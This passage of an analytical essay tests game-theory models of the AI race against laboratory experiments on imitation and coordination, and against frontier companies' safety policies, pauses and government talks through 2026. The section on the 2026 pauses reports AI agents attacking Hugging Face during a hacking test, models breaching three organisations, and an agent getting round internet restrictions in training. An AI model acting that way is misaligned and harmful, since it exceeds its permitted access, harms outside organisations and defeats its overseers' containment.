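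In the groups with fixed neighbours, Traulsen and colleagues compared 5,760 decisions with the rule of repeating the last choice of whoever earned most among the player and their neighbours. At the start, 62% of choices followed the rule, and Zheng and colleagues cite that figure as the share due to imitation. But players had only two options, so random choices would have followed the rule about half the time. Traulsen and colleagues allow for this in their model of the data. They treat the 38% of choices that broke the rule as random and assume that another 38% were random but followed it by luck, which leaves 24% for imitation. Random choices became rarer by about 4% per round, so the same calculation gives roughly 69% imitation by the last decision.

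Even the 69% may include people who weren't copying anyone. Defecting is the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma, so a student who had worked this out and always defected would usually have followed the rule too. In about a quarter of all the decisions, the student and all four neighbours had just made the same choice, nearly always to defect, so repeating that choice counted as imitation.

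The experiment gives some support to the pairwise imitation rule used in the AI race models. Students were more likely to switch if a neighbour who had chosen differently had earned much more than they had. The estimated selection intensity, with payoffs in euros, is 1.2, which means a 77% chance of copying a neighbour who earned €1 more and a 53% chance of copying one who earned 10 cents more. However, defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators facing the same payoff gap, whereas the standard rule gives both the same chance of switching.

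The results fit the assumption of rare mutation much less well. When a student and all their neighbours had made the same choice, the student still switched about a quarter of the time, though there was no other choice to copy. Even if companies experimented only a tenth as often as these students, their rate would be far above the limit of 1 in 10,000 for a population of 100.

People also copy what is common, whether or not it earns them more. The students were most likely to cooperate when all four neighbours had just cooperated, which is when defecting would have earned them the most. Zheng and colleagues report that more recent experiments confirm that people often respond to what others do instead of what they earn. If AI developers follow the majority, payoffs don't affect their choices. The speed factor, the setback probability and the zones that determine when to regulate then become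 irrelevant, and developers adopt whichever behaviour, safe or unsafe, is already most common.

People who seem to be responding to others are sometimes learning from their own results. In a public-goods game, members of a group pay into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. Contributions usually start high and then fall. Cooperative people may be retaliating against those who pay little, or confused people may be discovering that paying in loses them money. Most experiments can't distinguish these explanations because they show players both what others paid and what they earned themselves. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) reports an experiment with 616 Swiss participants that separated the two kinds of information, and concludes that self-interested learning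 matters more.

### Four firms with different information

*Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* suggests that researchers could learn which rules people use by controlling what the players can see during a game. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) had already done this in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* for Cournot markets, in which firms choose how much to produce. Each market had four firms, close to the number of leading AI companies.

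The 120 participants, mostly students in Berlin, played 40 rounds against the same three rivals. In theory, total output should be 79.2 if everyone plays the Nash equilibrium and 99 if everyone copies the most profitable firm. The researchers varied what players knew about demand and costs, and whether they saw each rival's output and profit:

| Knowledge of demand and costs | Sees each rival's output and profit | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
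|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 82.6 |
| Complete | Yes | 91.6 |
| None | No | 93.6 |
| Partial | Yes | 96.4 |
| None | Yes | 138.9 |

Players who understood the market and saw only their rivals' total output came close to the Nash equilibrium. Showing them each rival's results raised output by 9 units, even though players don't need that information to calculate a best response. When players had partial knowledge of the market, output came close to the 99 units that imitation predicts. In the bottom row, players lost money in almost every round, and Huck and colleagues suspect that some of them didn't understand the situation.

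Individual decisions follow the same pattern. When players with complete information had a chance to change their output, they moved on average 37% of the way towards the best response and 11% of the way towards the most profitable firm's output. Players who saw their rivals' profits but lacked full information about the market moved about 45% of the way towards the most profitable firm's output. In every group that could work out their rivals' average output, players also moved towards that average, which is more evidence that people follow what is common.

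The players with complete information also had an on-screen calculator that, like an analyst, could work out the most profitable response to any output by the others. They used it in more than half the rounds where they could change their own output. Having the calculator reduced imitation but didn't eliminate it.

An AI company probably resembles different groups of players for different decisions. It can estimate fairly well what an earlier release would earn, so for that decision it resembles the players with complete information. Nobody can calculate the probability of a disaster, so on that question the company is closer to the players who could see their rivals prosper without knowing why.

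Not every experiment of this kind has found imitation. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) also tested whether players in a Cournot market copy successful rivals, and reported that the players seemed "rather reluctant to imitate".

### What changes in a long game

Forty rounds were too few to show how experienced players behave. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, extended the game to 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Their 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played in markets of two or three firms and changed partners twice. They saw everyone's output and profit, but the experimenters told them almost nothing about how output affected profit.

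The upper half of the table gives the theoretical benchmarks for each firm's output, and the lower half shows what the median player did.

| Output per firm | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Price equals cost | 6 | 4 |
| Rounds 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Rounds 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Rounds 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |

For the first 50 rounds, the players behaved much as imitation models predict and competed away most of their profits. Then they began to cut output. Pairs kept cutting past the Nash equilibrium until they were close to the highest joint profit. Groups of three also cut output, but more slowly, and most never got that close.

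Friedman and colleagues estimated how much weight players gave to different rules. With two firms, the weight on copying the larger producer fell from 0.59 in the first 50 rounds to 0.10 in the last 50, while the weight on matching the rival's output, regardless of profit, rose from 0.01 to 0.32. With three firms, the weight on copying the largest producer fell from 0.66 to zero, and the weight on matching the rivals' average output rose from roughly zero to 0.56. Players also tended to continue changes that had raised their profit and reverse changes that had lowered it.

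Matching punishes a firm that raises its output, because its rival does the same and both earn less. They can then cut output together. Pairs got better at this with practice, and their periods of high joint profit lengthened from an average of 24 rounds in the first 400 to 174 in the last 400. By then, the players resembled the conditionally safe developers in the baseline model, who copy their rival's last move.

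The players reached that outcome without learning the theory. In a quiz after some of the sessions, all 12 players from two-firm markets knew that they could gain by producing more when the other firm was holding back output. None of them knew that raising output above the Nash level would lower their profit. So the experienced players were neither imitating success nor working out best responses.

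Holding back output in these markets corresponds to staying safe in the AI race, because both require a firm to give up an immediate advantage for a better joint result. The pairs in this experiment began as imitators but learned to hold back output, whereas two firms that only imitated each other would never settle on safety.

Two features of the experiment made this easier for the players than it would be for AI developers. A firm lost only a few seconds of profit when a rival took advantage of it, whereas in the baseline race a developer can lose the whole prize if a rival is unsafe for one round. The players also needed about 50 rounds before they began to change. Fifty rounds would take just over four years at one decision a month, or 67 years if each round is a formal revision of a safety policy every 16 months, as in the OpenAI example.

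More time to think may not make up for fewer rounds. The Santa Cruz students played their first 50 rounds in about three minutes, compared with over an hour in earlier experiments, and the results were similar. But these players had little information to think about, so a company that understands its market might get more out of the extra time.

### Two, four and five competitors

Restraint becomes much harder as the number of firms grows. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier Cournot experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. They found some collusion with two firms and output around the Nash level with three. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive and usually settled at or above the Nash output. In a few of them, the price fell nearly to cost.

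Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the 1,200-round experiment and again found that pairs learned to restrict output. Even in a game this long, none of their four-firm markets did so permanently, and average output in those markets always stayed above the Nash level.

The AI industry has roughly five companies at the frontier, which puts it on the unfavourable side of this divide. The governments of the United States and China are on the favourable side, if each can control its own companies. The two governments could therefore more plausibly learn restraint from experience than the companies could, although the governments have even fewer rounds in which to learn it.

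Output above the Nash level is also hard to explain if the players are choosing best responses, but the spite effect predicts it for imitators. For markets with four or more firms, the evolutionary model correctly predicts output above the Nash level, though it gets the amount wrong.

### A game that one player can spoil

In Cournot markets, every firm is tempted to produce more. When a setback is likely enough, developers in an AI race may instead prefer to be safe as long as everyone else is, and they then need to trust each other. The closest laboratory equivalent is the minimum-effort game, made famous by *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990).

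Each player picks an effort level from 1 to 7, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest level in the group. Suppose a player earns 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest level, minus 10 cents times their own level. Each player then earns $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and 70 cents if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns only 10 cents. Everyone picking the same level is a Nash equilibrium, whichever level it is, but everyone earns more at the higher ones.

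In groups of 14 to 16, effort fell to the lowest level within a few rounds. Pairs who stayed together mostly reached the highest.

Caution can explain why the large groups failed. With these payoffs, choosing 7 over 1 is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will choose 7 is at least 50%. A player with one partner therefore needs 50% confidence in that partner. If the others decide independently, a player needs about 84% confidence in each of four others, as among five AI companies, and about 96% in each of 15.

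Imitation can also explain a group's fall from 7 to 1. If everyone chooses 7 and one player drops to 6, that player's earnings fall from $1.30 to $1.20, but the others earn only $1.10. Imitators would copy the player who dropped, and repeated steps like this would take the group down to 1. Crawford (1991) argued in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that the patterns in these experiments closely match predictions from Maynard Smith's theory of evolution.

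The pairs are a better test because the same arithmetic applies to them. A player who drops from 7 to 6 earns 10 cents more than their partner, so two imitators should also end up at 1. Most real pairs climbed to 7 instead, which suggests that players cared more about their own earnings than about coming out ahead, and trusted their partner to respond.

Coordination has failed in some experiments even with only two players. But large groups can succeed if they start small. In a later experiment, researchers began with a few people who coordinated well and gradually added newcomers. The larger groups kept up high effort only when the newcomers could see the group's history. A safe equilibrium among a few AI companies might survive the arrival of new competitors in the same way, but only if the newcomers could verify that the others had been safe.

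### From students to companies

Most of these players were students playing for small sums. The Santa Cruz group earned $21 each on average, and the Berlin group about $14.50. AI companies have far more to lose, and they have boards, lawyers and analysts to advise them.

Burton-Chellew and West (2012), in *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma*, found that contestants on a British game show cooperated less when the prize was larger. In the show, two contestants decide whether to split a prize or try to take all of it. They came from many walks of life and often played for very large sums. Each pair met only once, however, so they couldn't develop the trust that long-standing rivals can.

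Evidence on professionals is thin. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* describes a 2014 experiment that included a sample of managers. Without communication, collusion was more frequent with two firms than with three, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among the managers. Managers may be less sensitive to the number of rivals, or the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

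Teams seem to reason better than individuals, at least in some games. David Cooper and John Kagel found in 2005 that two-person teams learned to play strategically sooner than individuals did in a game where an established firm tries to keep a competitor out of its market. A company's leadership is also a team, though its members may disagree about the goal as well as how to reach it.

In a 2014 study by Brad LeVeck and colleagues, 102 experienced policy and business elites played an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The elites rejected low offers more often than students did, although each rejection cost them money. They don't fit the assumption that players care only about their own earnings. But if leaders would take a loss to punish a rival, their threats to retaliate if that rival breaks a safety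 agreement are easier to believe.

The effect of having more rivals probably carries over to companies better than any other result in these experiments. Even a careful analyst would see that four rivals are harder to trust than one, so the effect doesn't depend on the students being naive. Companies can also do things that the players couldn't, such as signing enforceable contracts with penalties or paying outsiders to inspect a rival, though competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on.

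Companies should be less likely to copy a rival simply because it earned more, since the Berlin players copied much less when they understood their market. The main reason to expect some copying anyway is that people imitate most in their first few rounds. An AI company may have skilled analysts and a long memory, but no company has raced to build superintelligence before.

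## What have AI firms and governments actually done in response to one another?

The leading AI companies have been able to compare safety policies since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first one. Because the policies are public and dated, they and the pauses and agreements of 2026 are the best evidence of how the real competitors respond to one another. But the sample is tiny, with only about five leading companies, and most of what outsiders know about their motives comes from the companies themselves.

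A company may adopt a rival's policy for reasons other than the rival's success with it. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a set of studies on how free markets and democracy spread, distinguishes four ways that one government's choice can affect another's. Under coercion, a powerful government or institution pushes a weaker one into a policy. Under competition, a government matches a rival to avoid losing investment or exports. Learning means adopting a policy because it worked elsewhere, and emulation means adopting it because respected peers or experts favour it, without knowing whether it works. The studies also test whether governments chose their policies independently.

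Only learning from success resembles the pairwise imitation rule. For AI companies, the main explanations predict different events before a policy changes:

| Why a company changes its policy | What should happen first |
|---|---|
| It copies success | The rival's policy visibly pays off |
| It follows respected peers | Peers or experts endorse the policy, whether or not it has paid off |
| It answers a rival's move | The rival becomes more careful or less careful |
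| It wants to change what rivals do | Nothing, because the company moves before its rivals |
| It obeys the law or public pressure | A law, a deadline or a scandal |

Customers and investors could also change how the industry behaves by moving their money towards careless or careful companies, even if no company changed its policy.

### How safety policies spread

The idea of "responsible scaling" came from outside the companies. In 2023 the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were developing a framework for it. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards it would then need. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* drew on this framework and on early government proposals. It committed the company to pause training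 or delay a release whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow the required safety procedures. Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy in its *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

Anthropic hoped that rivals would follow. It wanted a "race to the top" in which companies and countries built on each other's frameworks, according to the introduction to *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. The policies then spread as follows:

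| Date | Event | Companies with a policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework, and sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promise to have one | 3 |
| March 2025 | METR counts nine more | 12 |
| December 2025 | METR counts the same twelve | 12 |

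Copying success can't explain OpenAI's decision, because three months was too short to find out whether Anthropic's policy worked, and OpenAI was the bigger company. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. It may be right, but the British government was promoting such policies at the same time, so OpenAI might have written a framework even if Anthropic hadn't. The government asked leading companies to publish their policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, and expected publication to help them share good practice.

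The simpler cause of the jump from three policies to twelve is a shared deadline. The companies had promised in Seoul to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and METR (2025) counted the twelve policies a month after that deadline. Simmons and colleagues found that privatisation, open capital markets and democracy all spread along an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, rising rapidly and then levelling off. The count of AI safety policies has roughly the same shape, which either imitation or a shared deadline can produce.

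Four more companies later joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a policy by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that hadn't, including Mistral in France and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks. None of China's six most prominent developers is among the twelve, although some of them compete closely with the American companies. Whether a company published a policy therefore seems to have depended more on its government and peers than on its competitors.

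The more demanding parts of these policies have spread less widely than the less demanding ones. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve policies include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. The policies of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI set none for halting development. This pattern fits emulation. Simmons and colleagues give the example of poor countries that signed treaties guaranteeing welfare rights they couldn't afford to provide.

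#### A tipping point among five companies

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how standards of conduct, or norms, spread among governments, and its account fits part of this history. Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a norm. Once roughly a third of all states have done so, the rest follow much faster, because the early adopters press them to and because governments want acceptance and esteem. Eventually nobody debates the norm. Women's suffrage, for example, took more than 80 years to reach its first twenty countries, in 1930, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

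Christiano and ARC Evals acted as the campaigners for AI safety policies, and the summits gave them a platform. But a tipping point means little among so few companies. Only two of the five frontier companies needed a policy for the industry to pass the one-third threshold, and OpenAI's framework was the second.

Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of a critical state is more useful here. A state is critical to a norm if the norm's purpose would suffer badly without that state's support. By December 1997, 124 states had joined the treaty against land mines. The United States refused, but the treaty could still do a lot of good without it. In the baseline AI race, a single unsafe developer can take the whole prize, so every frontier company is critical, and an agreement among four out of five may not hold.

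#### From company policy to law

Governments then turned the companies' safety frameworks into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to define levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in all three places.

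Here the regulators copied the frameworks of the companies they regulate before anyone knew whether those frameworks prevented disasters. The Californian law also changed the companies' incentives, because a company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty, not just its reputation. But the law lets each company define the thresholds in its framework, so a company can still loosen its policy legally.

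### Making safety depend on rivals

Companies had begun to loosen their policies before these laws took effect. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic went further and removed its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind.

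Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains its departure from the company's old policy as a response to a "collective action problem". Under the old policy, Anthropic aimed to keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The company argues that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious list of measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to carry out alone.

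Anthropic reasoned strategically by predicting what would happen if it paused and its rivals didn't, a situation that, according to its policy, "has not yet arisen". It did not claim that a careless rival had earned more. In the payoff table of the baseline race, a developer who stays safe against an unsafe rival gets nothing, so promising unconditional safety is a bad strategy for anyone who expects unsafe rivals.

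The company's public explanations don't entirely match, though. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. That sounds like a response to something competitors were already doing. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

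Some of the reasons would apply even to a company with no competitors. Anthropic found that its tests often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that doesn't prove they would help someone make a weapon. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic quotes a RAND report that describes the highest standard of protection against theft by hostile states as "currently not possible".

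Finnemore and Sikkink suggest looking for justifications to tell whether a norm exists, even when someone breaks it. The United States explained at length why it still needed land mines in South Korea, which it would have had no reason to do if it hadn't recognised a norm against them. Anthropic likewise published a long account of why it was changing its policy. By early 2026, a company that dropped a pause commitment felt it had to explain itself, but the norm against doing so was too weak to stop it.

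#### What the new clauses commit Anthropic to

An appendix to the new policy ties some of Anthropic's safeguards directly to the conduct of its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
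| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

The promise to delay while in the lead may rarely apply. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which may not count as a significant lead.

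The promise to match careful competitors works like the conditionally safe strategy, and it leads to two equilibria. If every company made this promise, they would all have to stay careful if they were already careful, but could all stay careless if they weren't. Anthropic's promise also applies only if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, is careful, so a single competitor without a convincing safety case releases Anthropic from it. If there are four such competitors and each independently has a 90% chance of being able to make a convincing safety case, the chance that all four can is 66%.

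The third row of the table is the closest these policies come to an imitation rule. But Anthropic would be copying safer developers, while developers in the baseline model copy those that earn more.

The old pledge also tested whether one company can slow its rivals by committing to caution. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it can if the commitment is convincing. Anthropic says that rivals adopted similar frameworks, but that the agreement it hoped for on risks and joint action mostly didn't follow. This is weak evidence against the model, because a pledge that a company can rewrite isn't very convincing. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, about once every four months. Most of these changes were small, but they show that a company can change its formal rules much faster than OpenAI's 16-month gap suggested.

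Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still contained the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Sixteen months later the policy no longer contained it, and a rival that had relied on it when setting its own pace would have had to reconsider.

### The pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. On 30 July, according to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work, and OpenAI did so again in September:

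| Company | What had happened | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face | Part of its training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August |
| Anthropic | The three breaches | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
| OpenAI | An agent in training got round internet restrictions on 20 September | Other training and tool use for its most capable models, and the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

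OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describe the summer measures. The Press Trust of India and Reuters reported the later measures.

Neither company seems to have copied a successful rival, since a company that has just stopped training has no new success to copy. Each had found serious trouble in its own systems, which is consistent with learning from its own results. But the breaches were much milder than the setbacks in the baseline model, and the companies lost only some weeks of work.

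Other causes are hard to rule out. Reuters reported that by August OpenAI could not be sure its model GPT-6 Astra had not reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. METR notes that OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model at that level, so the company may partly have been following its own rules. It was also under political pressure. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. News reports also disagree about what triggered the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the incident of 20 September, but the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

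Anthropic's pauses also show why a written policy shouldn't be treated as a company's strategy. In February it gave up its binding commitment to pause, though in April it added to its policy that it might pause even in situations the appendix doesn't cover. It then paused some work in the summer and, according to the statement StanislavKrym quoted, suspended pretraining for six weeks in November. Someone who knew only that Anthropic had dropped its pledge would probably have predicted fewer pauses.

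### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right".

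This exchange took days, too little time for anyone to know whether inviting evaluators in would benefit a company. Altman was responding to a rival's move, and in his essay Amodei openly tried to change what rivals would do. Evaluators are a sensible place to start, because they can show competitors that a company is as careful as it claims. A strategic player needs such evidence before it can safely slow down. A developer following the pairwise imitation rule wouldn't provide it, because it never considers how its own conduct looks to others.

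The companies also chose the easiest proposal. A company that hosts evaluators loses some secrecy and convenience but doesn't have to give up a lead. Musk gave up nothing by agreeing, and a company that wanted its rivals to slow down while it carried on would also say it agreed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His position makes sense if each company can judge its own risks and bears most of the consequences of its mistakes, because it can then slow down when it needs to without an agreement. But in a race where caution means losing, each company has a reason to delay less than it would if the others were delaying too.

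#### Washington and Beijing

Two weeks later, Meta signed the White House accord along with its main American rivals. This could mean that a government can bring in a company its peers couldn't persuade, or that the accord commits its signatories to very little. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and carries no penalty.

The lack of a penalty matters in the strategic version of the race, because even a fairly small penalty can greatly reduce how confident a developer must be that its rival will choose safety before doing so itself. The audits that the accord calls for could still help if rivals learned the findings and became more confident in one another as a result.

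The talks between the United States and China fit the imitation model even less well, since neither country has yet won anything the other could copy. Späth (2026) argues in *The Great AI Game* that the two countries are in a contest where coming first matters a great deal. Other countries are playing a different game, because openly available models have regularly caught up with the frontier within months and are good enough for most purposes. If so, only two states are racing for the frontier, which is the case most of the strategic models describe.

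The two governments agreed to their dialogue in September and planned the next exchange for November at the latest, Axios and Reuters reported. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint depends on detecting breaches quickly. The governments' channel for AI incidents is a small step towards that, but a government that was secretly speeding up would have no reason to report itself. Restraint wasn't the American position in any case. In the week of the agreement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

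American policy towards the companies remained unsettled for the rest of the year. In October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. By the end of November, leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI had called for new limits on AI development. Semafor had reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no company could slow down alone without regulators. A company that wants to be safe but expects to lose to a careless rival has good reason to ask for a rule that binds both. But a company that wants to burden smaller competitors would also ask for rules, and might make much the same public statements.

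### Has the market rewarded carelessness?

None of these episodes is a clear case of a company copying a rival because the rival earned more. The evolutionary account best fits the spread of the written policies, where companies did copy one another, though more to follow peers and meet a deadline than to pursue profits. The clauses about competitors, the evaluator pledges and the talks between governments need a strategic explanation because they all depend on what each side expects the other to do. Companies may still copy successful rivals in matters they don't announce, such as how much testing to skip before a release.

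Evolution could also work through the market, but the available figures don't show a simple pattern. Anthropic, which had the first safety policy, was earning at an annualised rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters. The Business Times reported that OpenAI's rate was a little over $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. These rates project a company's recent income over a whole year, and the two companies may calculate them differently.

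Anthropic's success could be evidence that caution helps AI firms succeed. It could also suggest that carelessness does, since Anthropic did so well in the year it dropped its pause pledge, but the timing supports this argument only weakly. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, the French site Clubic reported, and more than half of that quarter had passed before the new policy took effect.

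Investors don't seem to have abandoned OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. In late September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI may not get that valuation. If it does, investors may be paying for its models' abilities or its growing revenue, despite its safety record.

More revenue figures wouldn't settle the question, because nobody has a good measure of how careless each company is. Published policies are a poor substitute, as Anthropic's pauses show. Companies also differ in model quality, access to computing power and their other businesses. Google and Meta, for example, can pay for AI with advertising revenue, so their income is weak evidence of how customers judge their safety.

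Even with a perfect measure of carelessness, five companies would be too few to show whether carelessness pays. If it had no effect on earnings, the more careless company would still earn more in at least eight of the ten possible pairs about 12% of the time, by chance.

The worst result of carelessness, a rare disaster, also hasn't appeared in any company's accounts, so executives may draw the wrong lesson from the figures. In one of the studies that Simmons and colleagues introduce, rich countries acted on evidence that cutting public employment helped their economies and largely ignored evidence that it didn't. An executive who already believes that safety slows the company down could read three years of revenue figures just as selectively.

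## Which policy advice survives a change of model?

The record of real companies is too short to show which model is right, but regulators still have to decide. They need to know which recommendations change when the model assumes developers plan rather than imitate, or when it has five developers rather than 100. Unless a source is named, the figures here are new calculations from the short-race payoffs. They use a speed factor of 1.5 and a scale on which a safe developer earns 1 when everyone is safe.

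### Regulate only in the dilemma zone

Han and colleagues advise regulators to restrain unsafe development when the setback probability lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), and otherwise to leave developers alone. The lower edge, 0.33, compares a world where everyone is safe with one where everyone is unsafe, so it needs no learning rule. The upper edge moves with the model:

| Who is racing | Upper edge |
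|---|---|
| Two strategic players who can coordinate | 0.67 |
| 100 imitators, racing in pairs | 0.78 |
| Five imitators, racing in pairs | 0.85 |
| Two imitators, or five in a single race | About 1 |

When the probability of a setback is between 0.33 and 0.67, all the models predict unsafe development, so the advice to regulate holds. Above 0.67 the models disagree, but a regulator may not need to know which is right. Han and colleagues say that regulating developers who would be safe anyway has no effect, so the only loss from an unnecessary safety rule is the expense of enforcing it. If a regulator wrongly trusts developers to be safe when the setback probability is 0.9, they earn 0.15 each instead of 1. Unless enforcement is very expensive, it makes sense to regulate whenever the setback probability is above 0.33.

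### Beware of over-regulation

Han and colleagues warn that, below the lower edge, a safety rule would destroy the gains from fast innovation. That warning depends on whose losses count, because in the baseline model a setback hurts only the developer that caused it.

Han and colleagues did test a version with wider harm, in which a setback for an unsafe developer also removes a fraction γ (gamma) of its safe rival's earnings. If γ is 0, the setback harms only the unsafe developer, and if γ is 1, the rival loses all its earnings too. On average, the safe rival keeps a fraction 1 − γp_r of what it would have earned, where p_r is the probability of a setback. In a short race with p_r = 0.6, raising γ from 0 to 1 cuts the safe rival's income from 1.8 to 0.7 per round, compared with 51 each for two safe developers. This change doesn't move either edge of the dilemma zone.

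In a long race without detection, the risk at which conditional safety spreads rises from 0.25 to 0.5 when γ increases to 1, so the range in which Han and colleagues wanted to encourage risk-taking disappears. They conclude that shared risk improves social welfare in long races, even though it means that disasters hurt more people.

The result arises because the model lets a setback harm safe rivals but omits any harm to another unsafe developer. If a setback to either of two unsafe developers instead wipes out the earnings of both, and their setbacks are independent, each keeps its earnings with probability (1 − p_r)². In the long race, safety then becomes collectively better above p_r = 0.29 instead of 0.5. In the short race, the lower edge falls from 0.33 to 0.18.

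None of this includes anyone outside the race. Let each setback cost the public h times what it costs the developer. Society then does better with safe development when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

| Public harm, as a multiple of the developer's loss | Lower edge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 17% |
| 9 | 3.3% |
| 99 | 0.33% |

Developers don't bear this harm, so their behaviour stays the same and the upper edge doesn't move. With h at 9, the dilemma zone for a large population of imitators runs from 3.3% to 78%, and little of the innovation zone remains.

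A fair calculation must also count the public's gains from AI. If successful development gives outsiders four times what it gives the developer, the total benefits to weigh against the harm are five times the developer's own. With h at 9, the lower edge is then about 12%. Over-regulation is a real possibility in any of these models, but only if the public's expected losses are small compared with its gains from speed.

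One reason to concentrate on private risk comes from the review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, which argues that many of the worst AI risks, unlike those of climate change, may fall first on developers and their immediate users. But if the payoff table contains only developers, harm to users isn't private risk. And when OpenAI's agents got out of control in July 2026, they broke into another company.

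In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues prefer rewards to punishment in some cases, because rewards speed up safe developers and so don't suppress innovation. If mutual help made safe developers 20% faster, two strategic players would have no reason to become unsafe once the probability of a setback exceeded 0.6, compared with 0.67 without help. But giving help slows the giver, so a safe developer that accepted help and gave none would pull ahead and take the prize. Rivals who plan ahead would therefore need a contract, or a government that paid for the help.

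### Reduce the number of competitors

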